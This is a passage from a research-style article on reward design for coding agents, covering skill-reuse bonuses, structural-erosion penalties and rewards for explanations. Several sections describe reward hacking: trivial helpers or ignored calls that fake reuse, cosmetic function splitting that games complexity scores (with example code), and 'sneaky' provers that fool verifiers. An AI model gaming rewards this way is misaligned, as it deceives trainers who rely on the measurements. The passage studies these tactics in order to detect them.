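2. Have the agent attempt the first task. It writes functions, called skills, and each one that runs without an error goes into the library.
3. Have the agent attempt the second task with that library available.
4. Score both tasks, and check whether the second used a skill from the first.

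In one scenario, the first task was to message the user's parents and siblings who had no Venmo account. The trained agent wrote five skills: two that logged in to the apps, one that found contacts by relationship, one that checked for Venmo accounts and one that sent the messages. The second task concerned siblings and roommates instead, and the agent completed it by calling all five skills.

Let r₁ and r₂ be the ordinary scores for the two tasks, from 0 to 1, where 1 means complete success. Let u be 1 if the second task uses a skill from the first, and 0 otherwise. The rewards are

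R₁ = r₁ + u if r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 1, otherwise R₁ = r₁

R₂ = r₂ + u if r₂ = 1, otherwise R₂ = r₂

The agent also receives a penalty of 1 if it ends a task without writing any code. SAGE calculates the advantage separately for each of the two tasks, as the reward minus the group mean.

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a pair of tasks, and every failure scores 0:

| Attempt | First task | Second task | Reuses a skill | R₁ | Advantage, first task | R₂ | Advantage, second task |
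|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | solved | solved | yes | 2 | +1 | 2 | +1.25 |
| B | solved | solved | no | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.25 |
| C | solved | failed | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 |
| D | failed | failed | no | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.75 |

Attempts A and B solved both tasks and differ only in reuse. Rewarding outcomes alone would give A, B and C each an advantage of +0.25 on the first task. With the bonus, A's advantage is +1 and B's is 0, so training reinforces the code that A wrote for the first task because A reused a skill from it to solve the second. Attempt C also reused a skill, but it gets no bonus because it failed the second task.

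The bonus can also discourage correct work. If all four attempts solved both tasks and only two reused a skill, the other two would have an advantage of −0.5 on each task. That makes sense when the second task calls for the same function, but otherwise the agent learns to reuse skills where they don't fit.

### What the bonus added

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and tested it on 56 new scenarios, counting a scenario as complete only if the agent solved all three tasks. SAGE completed 60.7% and plain GRPO completed 51.8%, a difference of five scenarios. SAGE also used 59% fewer tokens. On a harder set of tests, which included apps the agent had not trained on, SAGE completed 32.4% of scenarios and GRPO completed 26.9%.

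Before this training, the researchers had fine-tuned the SAGE model on 1,129 successful examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which plain GRPO did not receive. They ran several variations to separate the effects:

| Version | Scenarios completed | Tasks completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 60.7% | 72.0% | 12.1 |
| SAGE model with an empty library at test time | 54.8% | 71.4% | 16.0 |
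| Bonus for solving both tasks, with or without reuse | 56.6% | 67.9% | 15.7 |
| Reward for outcomes only | 55.4% | 69.8% | 13.1 |
| Plain GRPO | 51.8% | 69.2% | 16.4 |
| Plain GRPO after the same fine-tuning | 51.2% | 66.1% | 12.8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 41.7% | 55.2% | 11.4 |

The expert examples did not help plain GRPO, so they can't explain the gain by themselves. But SAGE seems to need them. Without them, its best versions completed 53.6% and 55.3% of scenarios, only slightly more than plain GRPO. Chains of three tasks completed 54.8%, which was also worse than pairs.

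The version rewarded only for outcomes also carried the library from one task to the next, so the reuse bonus accounts for the difference between 55.4% and 60.7%, or about three scenarios. Both figures average three test runs of one trained model, so they don't capture variation between training runs. The bonus also made the agent use skills more often, but its success rate when using them was about the same with either reward, so there is less evidence that the bonus produced better skills.

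Emptying the library barely changed the share of individual tasks the agent solved, but cut the share of scenarios it completed by 6 points. A likely reason is that tasks sharing functions tend to succeed or fail together. The library mainly made the agent quicker and more consistent.

The paired tasks are also very similar, and some have the same instructions for different users. An agent can earn the bonus by turning a name or a date into a parameter, which takes some generalisation but much less than preparing for an unforeseen request. By default, the tests limited each library to skills from the same scenario. When the agent had to search all its skills for those that fitted the task description, scenario completion fell to 56.0%.

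SAGE's instructions also forbid skills from calling other skills, so it doesn't produce a layered design like DreamCoder's sorting program. To reward abstractions that help in a large project, a trainer would have to lift that rule and use second tasks that are less similar to the first.

### Libraries that nobody reuses

Researchers have reported gains from skill libraries that other systems hardly used. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined two such systems for mathematics. One of them, LEGO-Prover, writes formal proofs and stores lemmas, which are small proved statements meant to help with later proofs. Of the more than 20,000 lemmas it had learned, only one appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in more. A search by name, which allowed for small edits, found only six reused lemmas.

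TroVE, the other system, writes Python functions to solve mathematics problems. In a run on 3,201 problems, it ended up with 15 functions and reused two of them in correct solutions, a test for prime numbers twice and a test for perfect squares once.

The researchers then prevented reuse in both systems. LEGO-Prover solved only one fewer problem out of 12 when each problem had a separate library. TroVE did better without its library in three of the four areas of mathematics tested, although the difference was statistically significant in only two.

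Much of the reported gain seems to have come from extra computing. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) gave the ordinary model as many attempts as TroVE, and its accuracy rose from the originally reported 12% to 24%. The paper also fixed an error in how TroVE chose its answers, after which TroVE reached 25%, but the difference between the two was not significant. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) found the same pattern with LEGO-Prover on newer models. Each LEGO-Prover attempt used about 6 times as much computing as the simpler method, or 14 times with o3-mini, and its advantage disappeared when both used the same amount of computing. The paper also found no sign that LEGO-Prover adapted old lemmas to new problems.

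These results show that a system can store functions and score higher without benefiting from those functions. They are weaker evidence against rewarding reuse, because neither system trained its model to reuse anything, and the problems may have shared little that Python's standard libraries don't already provide. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggest trying GRPO with a reward that might be based on compression.

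SAGE supports that suggestion. Before training, Qwen completed 30.7% of tasks when asked to build and use a skill library, and 39.2% as an ordinary agent. After training, the skill-library approach did better. Extra computing at test time can't explain the result, because the trained agent took fewer steps and wrote less text than one trained with plain GRPO.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey by Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), sets a standard that would reveal when a library goes unused. To show that an agent has improved, a researcher should compare it with a frozen copy under matched conditions, on tasks that played no part in the update. SAGE's test with an empty library comes close to this, although the scenario labels made the right skills unusually easy to find.

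### How a model could fake reuse

The easiest way to earn a reuse bonus is to write a trivial helper that almost any later task will need. SAGE gives the same bonus for one reused skill as for five. In the Venmo example, reusing only the function that logs in to the phone would have earned the same bonus as reusing the whole set. SAGE's instructions forbid functions that only return the result of a single app command, and fixed values such as a particular email address. But the reward does not check either rule, so with enough training a model could learn to ignore them.

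A trainer could use compression as a check, giving the bonus only for functions that shorten the total code, including their definitions. Suppose a model turns the test `order_value >= 100` into a function. If the original test takes 3 tokens, a call takes 4 and the definition takes 10, the function makes the code longer however often later tasks use it, so it would earn no bonus. This check would sometimes be too strict. If the shop raises the minimum order for free shipping to €120, having the test in one place is useful even though it saved no tokens.

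Another check is whether a new skill improves on the existing ones. *Skill1* (2026) rewards a skill by

reward = r − U

where r is the score of the task that produced it, and U is the highest recent success rate among the stored skills that the agent retrieved for the task. If the best of them has a rate of 0.9, a success earns only 0.1, while a rate of 0.2 leaves 0.8 to earn. This makes near-copies unprofitable in areas the library already covers. However, the agent earns this reward before any later task has used the new skill, so it works better alongside a reuse bonus than in place of one.

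A model could also call an old function and ignore the result. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes a similar problem in research agents, called tool-call hacking. The agent makes the tool calls that earn a reward, but its reasoning does not depend on what the tools return. For code, the trainer can test for dependence by replacing the old function with one that returns a wrong value and rerunning the follow-up tests. If they still pass, the call probably did nothing useful. The trainer should also adopt RepoReuse's rules and count each function once, so repeated calls earn nothing extra.

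Premature generality is harder to catch, because the author may add options in case a later task needs one. The shipping function could gain settings for currencies, couriers and discount schemes, like the factories and registries that Beck noticed in small projects. A bonus for reuse alone encourages this, since unused options don't reduce the reward. Counting their length in the total penalizes them. Varying the follow-up tasks enough that no fixed set of options covers them all also helps.

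When one model is both author and successor, as in SAGE, it can learn to write functions that earn the reuse bonus and to call them whether or not they help. A frozen successor with no reuse bonus has no incentive to call functions that don't help. It may still ignore good functions, as the agents in RepoReuse did, so the trainer should not expect a particular rate of reuse.

Even honest reuse can be a mistake, because two rules may match only by coincidence. Suppose the returns code calls `base_price`, the follow-up tests pass and the author earns the bonus. The shop then switches to a cheaper courier for returns. If the successor changes the prices inside `base_price`, every delivery charge changes too. A trainer who stops after the second task would miss this problem. To detect it, the trainer has to set a third task that changes one of the two rules, and check that the other still gives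 the right price.

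## How to measure structural erosion and use it as a penalty

Some damage builds up over many changes. For example, each request may add a few branches to the same function until that function does most of the program's work. A trainer can look for this without a successor by measuring the program after every change and penalizing the author when complexity becomes concentrated in one place. This requires a program that grows through a long series of changes and a measure of how its complexity is distributed.

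### Programs that grow by checkpoints

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) provides both. An agent writes a program from an initial specification, then updates it to meet further specifications, each extending the last. At each stage, called a checkpoint, the agent continues from its own code in a new session, with no memory of earlier ones. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, such as its commands and output, so the agent chooses the internal structure and must build on it at later checkpoints. The hidden tests also check only external behavior.

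In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool only has to search Python files for fixed text or simple patterns. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches that follow the structure of the code, then automatic fixes, then three more languages. An agent that hard-codes `*.py` in its search loop passes the first checkpoint but has to restructure the loop at the second. One solution ended with a 117-line function that contained nearly all of the program's branching.

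Orlanski and colleagues first give each function a complexity mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

CC is cyclomatic complexity and SLOC is the number of source lines. The square root keeps length from outweighing complexity. Structural erosion is the share of the mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

erosion = (total mass of functions with CC > 10) / (total mass of all functions)

A second score covers redundant code:

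verbosity = (lines that match a rule for wasteful code or duplicate other lines) / (all lines of code)

A typical rule flags `a < b and b < c`, which Python programmers can shorten to `a < b < c`. Each line counts once, even if it matches several rules.

Suppose the tangled shipping calculator is one of three functions in a program, and the shop starts delivering to two more regions. An agent adds the new regions in the existing style, with three prices for each.

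| Function | CC before | Lines before | Mass before | CC after | Lines after | Mass after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_order` | 4 | 16 | 16.0 | 4 | 16 | 16.0 |
| `print_receipt` | 3 | 9 | 9.0 | 3 | 9 | 9.0 |
| `shipping_cost` | 6 | 12 | 20.8 | 12 | 24 | 58.8 |
| Total | | | 45.8 | | | 83.8 |

Before the change, no function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 0. Afterwards, erosion is 58.8 / 83.8, or 0.70. In the rule-based version, the same change only involves adding two entries to a table, so the function's complexity stays at 3 and erosion stays at 0.

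### How fast agents' code erodes

The paper has grown considerably since its first version:

| | First version | Newest version |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 20 | 36 |
| Checkpoints | 93 | 196 |
| Models | 11 | 15 |
| Runs in which erosion rose | 80% | 77% |
| Runs in which verbosity rose | 89.8% | 75.5% |
| Most checkpoints solved by one model | 17.2% | 14.8% |
| Human repositories for comparison | 48 | 473 |

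A checkpoint counts as solved only if the program passes all its tests, including those from earlier checkpoints. No model solved a whole problem in either version. The larger set seems harder, since Claude Opus 4.6, the leader in the first version, fell from 17.2% to 9.7%.

In the newest version, the average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7 per program, and the average complexity of a program's worst function rose from 27.5 to 69.0. The clearest example is a resource manager that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote over eight checkpoints. Its `main` function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity from 13 to 92. The program first used a standard library to read command-line options, but by the end the agent had replaced the library with its own loop. The loop handled each of seven options in two nearly identical branches, and one helper function could have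 replaced all fourteen branches.

Code written by people is less eroded and less verbose than the agents' code. Across the 473 Python repositories, erosion averaged 0.34, compared with 0.68 for the agents' checkpoints, and verbosity averaged 0.19, compared with 0.44. Popularity made little difference to erosion, which averaged 0.33 in hobby projects and 0.37 in the most popular projects. Erosion rose in 53% of the human repositories, at a median rate of 0.005 per sampled commit, while the agents' rate was 0.026 per checkpoint. These rates are hard to compare because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small program, where one bad function has a large effect on the ratio. The difference in average scores is firmer evidence, although a high score does not always mean that a project is neglected. The scientific library SciPy scores 0.44 for erosion. Hugging Face's Transformers library scores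 0.45 for verbosity, mainly because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

Asking agents for better code helps at the start. Orlanski and colleagues tried a prompt that told agents to avoid huge functions, deep nesting, trivial wrappers and similar faults. Average erosion fell from 0.64 to 0.42 for GPT 5.3 Codex, from 0.51 to 0.28 for GPT 5.4, and from 0.49 to 0.21 for GPT 5.5. But the code still got worse from checkpoint to checkpoint, except with GPT 5.4, whose code improved. GPT 5.5 also solved fewer checkpoints with the prompt, 18 (9.2%) instead of 29 (14.8%). A prompt that required a plan before any code had similar effects. The initial benefit may disappear on single requests, since Kadam found that quality prompts left complexity almost unchanged when the model made only one call.

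Low erosion also doesn't mean that a model is capable. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, GPT 5.5 has the lowest erosion (0.494) and solves the most checkpoints, but MiniMax M2.7 running in Claude Code has the second lowest (0.500) and solves only 2.6% of checkpoints. MiniMax M2.7's erosion is 0.746 in another agent program, so the score depends on the agent program as well as the model.

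*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested newer models on 35 of the problems. In one group of runs, the agent received no messages about quality. In a second, it received general advice on clean code after every turn that changed the program. In a third, the advice came with a list of the functions the agent had just changed whose complexity exceeded 6. The table shows the average erosion of the final programs. The figures for the runs without messages are approximate.

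| Model | No message | Advice | Advice and complexity list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.43 | 0.05 | below 0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.63 | 0.43 | below 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.71 | 0.53 | below 0.01 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.83 | 0.70 | below 0.01 |

Without intervention, newer models still produce heavily eroded programs, but with the list, average erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. A prompt at the start of each checkpoint lowered initial erosion, but erosion usually kept rising. A measurement after every change almost eliminated it. This suggests that a penalty applied after each change might work.

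### Charging for each increase

A trainer could add such a penalty to the test result, r, like this:

reward = r × (1 − λ × max(0, E₁ − E₀))

E₀ is the erosion of the code the agent received, E₁ is the erosion of the code it left, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose three attempts at adding the two regions all start from the tangled program. The first replaces the separate prices with rules, the second adds six more prices, and the third gets a price wrong. With λ = 0.5, their rewards are 1, 0.65 and 0, and their GRPO advantages are +0.45, +0.10 and −0.55. If the reward depended only on the tests, the advantages would be +0.33, +0.33 and −0.67.

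Multiplying by r means that only working code can earn anything, which rules out the empty programs that Yao and colleagues saw.

The penalty should apply to the increase in erosion rather than its level, because the agent did not write all the code it inherits. If a project already has an erosion of 0.80, penalizing the level would cut the reward for a clean fix to 0.6. This doesn't matter when every attempt passes, because the inherited part of the penalty is the same for all of them and cancels out when the group average is subtracted. But when some attempts fail, the penalty shrinks the gap in reward between success and failure, so the model learns less from solving problems in messy projects.

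The formula gives no credit for reducing erosion, so refactoring goes unrewarded. But giving credit would encourage an agent to rewrite code unrelated to the request. In ChainSWE's Amaranth example, such rewrites caused the next fix to fail.

Because erosion is a ratio, the same kind of harm raises it less as the program gets worse or larger. If the shop adds another region to the tangled calculator, its complexity reaches 15 and its length 30 lines. Erosion rises from 0.70 to 0.77, so the penalty is only a tenth of the one for the previous request, although the agent has done the same kind of harm. In large projects the penalty nearly vanishes. Chapados and colleagues also had agents update established Python projects to their next release. The original code had an average erosion of 0.33, and agents that received only the general advice changed it by less than 0.001 on average. A penalty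 that small would have no effect in plain GRPO, but in the version that divides by the standard deviation, it could have a large and mostly random effect whenever every attempt passed.

One remedy is to penalize the share of newly added mass that goes into functions above the limit. In the tangled style, that share is 100% for both requests in the example, and it would still be 100% if the calculator were part of a million-line project.

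### Splitting functions to lower the score

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, warn that models look for easy ways to raise a reward, and give as an example splitting code into artificially small functions to game a complexity metric. They mention this in passing, while explaining how Cursor trains its model on users' reactions, and don't describe a run in which it happened. But the trick is easy to carry out on the shipping program. The agent moves each region's prices into a separate function:

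```python
def island_cost(weight, order_value):
    if order_value >= 100:
        return 4
    if weight > 2:
        return 13
    return 9
```

It does the same for the other three regions, and `shipping_cost` only picks the right function:

```python
def shipping_cost(weight, region, order_value):
    if region == "island":
        return island_cost(weight, order_value)
    if region == "highlands":
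        return highlands_cost(weight, order_value)
    if region == "abroad":
        return abroad_cost(weight, order_value)
    return mainland_cost(weight, order_value)
```

Each regional function has a complexity of 3, and `shipping_cost` now has 4. No function exceeds the limit of 10, so erosion falls from 0.70 to 0 and the attempt earns the full reward of 1, the same as the attempt that replaced the prices with rules. But the program contains the same 11 `if` statements as before, and the island supplement is still implicit in three numbers. The agent could earn the same reward by moving only one region's prices out of the original function, which would lower that function's complexity to 10.

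Chapados and colleagues checked how much of their result came from splitting. In the final programs, they moved the code of every eligible function called only once back to the place that called it, then measured erosion again. For DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, only 8 to 18% of the difference between runs with and without the complexity list remained. Most of the improvement therefore depended on moving code into functions that were called only once.

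Some of the reduction in erosion may still reflect better code. A single-use function with a good name can help a reader, as the named helpers in commons-bcel did. Chapados and colleagues judged that 17 of the 20 largest reductions from the DeepSeek and GLM runs divided the code into distinct, testable concepts. Total branching also fell by 14 to 21% for the three models, which splitting alone can't explain. But when agents rebuilt whole libraries from their specifications, total branching changed by less than 4% for DeepSeek and GLM, even though erosion fell by about half.

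These agents also had less reason to cheat than a model in training would. They received a list and some advice, including a warning against arbitrary one-line wrappers, but their score did not depend on following the advice. Over thousands of tasks, reinforcement learning would favour whatever lowered measured erosion with the least effort.

A trainer has several ways to catch a cosmetic split, each with a drawback:

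- Measure erosion again after putting single-use functions back. The split calculator returns to 0.70, while the rule-based one stays at 0. But a well-organised program that calls each of its steps once would collapse into one long function and look eroded.
- Count all the branches in the program. The split calculator has 11 branches in its pricing code and the rule-based one has 2. An agent could still beat this count with a table of all 12 prices, which needs very few branches and hides the supplement just as well.
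- Penalise duplication too. The four regional functions differ only in their names and numbers. A detector that ignores such differences would mark 24 of the program's 57 lines as duplicates, for a verbosity of at least 0.42.
- Penalise single-use functions directly. The blog post that announced the benchmark, also called *SlopCodeBench*, defined verbosity this way, adding the share of functions that were trivial wrappers or had only one caller. The paper's formula leaves this out. As a penalty it would hit the 17 sensible reductions as well as the other three.

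The duplication check looks the most useful of these, because the fault in the split calculator is its copied structure. In the experiment by Chapados and colleagues, verbosity and erosion both fell for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, so those agents were probably not splitting code into copies.

### Whether erosion predicts later failure

A penalty on erosion is useful only if eroded code causes problems later. Orlanski and colleagues tested this on their own data by correlating each program's scores with the agent's results at the next checkpoint. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

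| Measure of the current program | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Average complexity of a function | −0.046 | 0.218 |
| Complexity of the worst function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Share of duplicated code | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion has practically no relationship with whether the next checkpoint succeeds and only a weak one with cost. Line count predicts both much better. The choice of formula doesn't explain the result. Orlanski and colleagues tried nine variants, with limits of 8, 10 and 12 and different weights for length, and the best reached −0.136 for the pass rate. A penalty on length is not the obvious alternative, because programs get longer as they do more, and later checkpoints have more old behaviour to preserve.

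A correlation across many models and problems could hide a real effect. Stronger models may write more eroded code and still pass more tests. In the paper's first version, Opus 4.6 had the highest erosion of the 11 models and solved the most checkpoints. Most agents' programs were also heavily eroded, which left little clean code to compare them with.

The feedback experiment avoids both problems because the same model works on the same problem with and without a list of complex code. Chapados and colleagues compared general advice alone with advice plus two reports, one on complexity and one on untested lines. By the last checkpoint, DeepSeek, GLM and Luna had spent several rounds building on programs with almost no erosion when they received the reports, and with a great deal when they did not. If erosion made later changes fail, the models should have passed more of the final tests with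 the reports. Instead, the share of hidden tests passed changed by −2.4 percentage points for DeepSeek, 0.0 for GLM and −2.8 for Luna. Across all four models the change was −1.7 points, with an interval from −3.6 to +0.1. Two further analyses, one of which counted missing results as zero, found a small but statistically significant loss.

So nearly eliminating erosion did not measurably improve correctness over three to eight checkpoints, and may have slightly reduced it. Chapados and colleagues suggest that the programs were too small for structure to matter, and that many failures come from misread specifications or missed edge cases in code that is already simple. The first explanation is plausible but untested. The second fits the evidence that later failures mostly come from inherited bugs. Similarly, Trivedi and Schmitt found that their agents succeeded equally often on clean and messy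 versions of the same project.

Cyclomatic complexity may also be a poor guide to what a language model finds hard. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) asked models to predict what programs would do. Of 94 combinations of model and task type with both right and wrong answers, only 12 showed more errors on programs with higher complexity, even by a lenient statistical standard. People may have more difficulty with such code, but the experiments did not test people changing it. For human maintainers, *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026) also says that cyclomatic complexity indicates structure and is not a validated measure of maintainability. It suggests measuring how often changes fail and how long they take.

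On this evidence, a trainer has little reason to sacrifice any correctness for lower erosion. A small penalty could still help choose between attempts that pass the same tests, if it is combined with a check for duplication. It would be more useful to find out first whether low erosion helps whoever works on the code next. A researcher could test this by setting follow-up tasks on pairs of programs from the feedback experiment that pass the same tests. Chapados and colleagues call for a similar benchmark, with long series of unseen changes, that would measure the correctness and cost of each change.

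## How to reward explanations that help the next reader

Someone who has to raise the island supplement in the tangled shipping calculator needs to know something that the code doesn't state. An author could supply it in a short note:

> The island supplement is €4 and is included in the 4, the 13 and the first 9. Customers pay only the supplement on orders of €100 or more.

The note puts a small piece of the program's theory, in Naur's sense, into words. A trainer can score it without judging the prose, by measuring what a reader can do with it:

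1. Freeze the code and have an author write a note about it.
2. Choose follow-up tasks that the author has not seen.
3. Have a reader attempt each task from the same code, once with the note and once without it.
4. Reward the author with the difference in success.

Suppose the reader completes four of ten tasks on the tangled version without the note and six with it. The note is then worth 0.2. Li and colleagues used this method to value the notes that their agents passed between coding tasks.

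Freezing the code matters because a model that wrote both the code and the note could earn more reward by making the code harder to understand. A note on the rule-based version might raise the reader's success only from seven tasks in ten to eight, so it would earn 0.1, while the note on the tangled version earns 0.2. To train a model on both at once, a trainer should base the reward on the reader's success rate when given the note, which is 0.8 for the rule-based version and 0.6 for the tangled one.

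When GRPO compares several notes on the same frozen code, the score without a note is the same for all of them and cancels out. The trainer still needs the runs without a note to find out whether any of the notes helps.

Researchers have trained models on what a reader can do with a text in at least three ways, mostly using mathematics problems.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Training on correct answers alone can make a model's writing worse. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded only the right answer (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). As training continued, the model's accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

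The researchers' remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier learns from labelled examples to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role it should write incorrect ones that the verifier accepts.

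The prover's new solutions then join the verifier's examples for the next round, so the verifier learns to catch the latest tricks.

For the reward, let v be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of its batch:

R = v if v is above 0 and the solution fits the role

R = −v if v is above 0 and the solution does not fit the role

R = −1 if v is 0 or below

A correct solution in the helpful role that scores 0.5 above average earns 0.5, and an equally convincing wrong one earns −0.5.

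Over successive rounds, people checked the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct much more often. But they were correct less often than solutions from the model trained only on answers, a gap the researchers call the legibility tax.

The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing budget. Training was unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of that budget. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

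*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes avoiding the tax by dividing the work between two models. One learns only to solve problems, and the other learns to translate the finished solutions into a form that is easy to check. In software, a separate model could similarly write the notes, but the code itself would stay as tangled as before.

Checking code is also an easier test than modifying it. A reader can confirm every total from the tangled calculator against the shop's price list and still not know which numbers include the island supplement.

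### Explanations that a student can follow

*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) trains a teacher model that receives a problem with its solution and writes an explanation connecting the two. The trainer then shows the problem and the explanation to a student model and measures the probability the student assigns to the correct solution. This gives even poor explanations a graded score, whereas a pass-or-fail test would give most of them zero.

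The reward from this work at Sakana AI, a company in Japan, is

reward = S − 3K

S is the average log-probability the student assigns to the tokens of the solution when given the explanation. K measures how surprising the explanation is to the student. For each token of the explanation, it compares the predictions of the teacher, which is given the solution, with those of the student, which is given only the problem and the explanation so far. K is large when the explanation includes a step the student couldn't predict from what came before. Both terms also give a little extra weight to the worst single token, so that one such step still matters in a long explanation.

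The teacher and the student each had 7 billion parameters. After training the teacher on about 17,000 mathematics and coding problems, the researchers used its explanations to train new students. They compared these students with others trained on the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, produced for the same problems.

| What the 7-billion-parameter student learned from | Mathematics and science, average of three tests | Coding problems |
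|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 39.2% | 31.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, tidied by another model | 46.6% | 36.1% |
| Teacher trained on the full reward | 49.5% | 34.6% |
| Teacher trained without the worst-token terms | 47.4% | – |
| Teacher trained without K | 34.1% | – |

Without K, the teacher learned to repeat the solution instead of explaining it. This scored well on S, which measures only how probable the solution is, but students trained on these texts did worse than students with no extra training.

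With K included, the reward seems to track usefulness. Cetin and colleagues took 16 explanations of each problem, ranked them by reward and trained a separate student on each rank. The correlation between rank and the student's performance was above 0.89.

The results for code are less encouraging. The small student learned slightly more about coding from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than from the teacher's explanations, and a student with 32 billion parameters learned about equally from both (71.1% and 71.2%). These were self-contained competition problems, so the test is weak evidence about explaining a large program. The students also trained on the explanations, whereas a successor usually just reads a note before starting work.

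### Hints that help a solver

In *RLAD* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2025), one model reads a problem without its solution and writes a hint, and another model tries to solve the problem using that hint. The researchers call these hints "abstractions", but they are short texts, not functions.

One problem, for example, is to find the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has a least common multiple of 2025. The hint is to describe each divisor by the exponents of its prime factors. The least common multiple is then 2025 exactly when, for each prime, some divisor in the set has the largest possible exponent. The same idea would help with many other problems about divisors.

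The hint writer's reward is the solver's success rate with the hint. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer with a hint and 0 for any answer without one, which encourages it to use the hints. Qu and colleagues compared success with and without a hint only when preparing the writer's first training examples. A stronger model, o4-mini, wrote these hints, and the researchers kept those that raised another model's success rate. Reinforcement learning doesn't include this comparison, so a useless hint can still earn a high reward if the problem is easy.

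On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the trained 1.7-billion-parameter solver scored 38.0% without hints and 42.5% with them. On a set of harder problems, hints raised its score only from 23.5% to 24.8%.

The hints help beyond the extra computing they use. When the solver made 16 attempts with each of 16 hints, at least one attempt succeeded on 71% of the AIME problems. A model trained to solve problems without hints reached 65% with the same number of attempts.

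The hints also helped o4-mini, a much stronger reader that had not trained with them, raising its score from 80.4% to 85.8%. But the small model that had trained without hints scored 34.9% with them, down from 37.9%. Weak readers may need to train with hints before hints help them.

In all three methods, the reader faces the same problem the author wrote about, but a note about a program has to help with a request nobody has made yet.

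### Instruction files in software projects

Many projects already contain text meant for the next agent. Files called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which agents read at the start of a session, typically describe the project, its conventions and the commands for building and testing it. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) quotes estimates of how common such files are, ranging from 5% of mature projects to 21.7% of projects that use agents.

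*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the controlled trials, found that instruction files had little effect on agents' success. The researchers ran four agents on 300 well-known tasks and on 138 new ones from 12 projects whose developers had written instruction files. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Files written by a model lowered it by 0.5 points on the well-known tasks and 2 points on the new ones, which could also be chance, and raised costs by 20 to 23%.

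The agents followed the instructions in the files. They used the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the project. But the project overviews that most of the files included did not help agents find the relevant code sooner. An agent can list directories and search the code itself, so an overview mostly repeats what the agent would soon find.

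Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested newer agents on 17 tasks from three projects, with three attempts at each:

| Text available to the agent | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| The project's instruction file | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Pages on different topics, to read when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The experiment was so small that even a true difference of 30 points would have shown up only 57% of the time. Khatri's inspection of near misses is more informative, and suggests that the agents lacked skill more than they lacked knowledge of the project. In one case, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but instead wrote code that retried after a failure.

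That example can also support the case for better notes. Whether to refresh early or retry late is a design decision, and a developer could write down the preferred approach and the reason for it. The project's instruction file did not turn any near miss into a success, but this shows only that the file lacked the right information, and different text might still have helped.

One file did contain something useful that was slow to discover, a warning that the full test suite of the compiler opshin takes more than 20 minutes. With this warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. Khatri noticed this pattern only afterwards, in five tasks, so the finding is tentative.

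*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger saving. Codex attempted 124 small changes from ten projects with and without the instruction file. With the file, the median running time fell by 29% and the median output by 17%. But the researchers didn't test whether the changes were correct. They also chose files that covered conventions, architecture and the project's purpose, and limited the tasks to 100 changed lines, so the saving may not apply to ordinary files or larger tasks.

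A good note also has to be where an agent will look. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) found that agents used instruction files about 27 times as often as API references, which describe a library's functions. It found no case of an agent following a reference from one document to another. Notes in a training run should therefore be self-contained and close to where the successor starts.

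### Whether design documents carry the design

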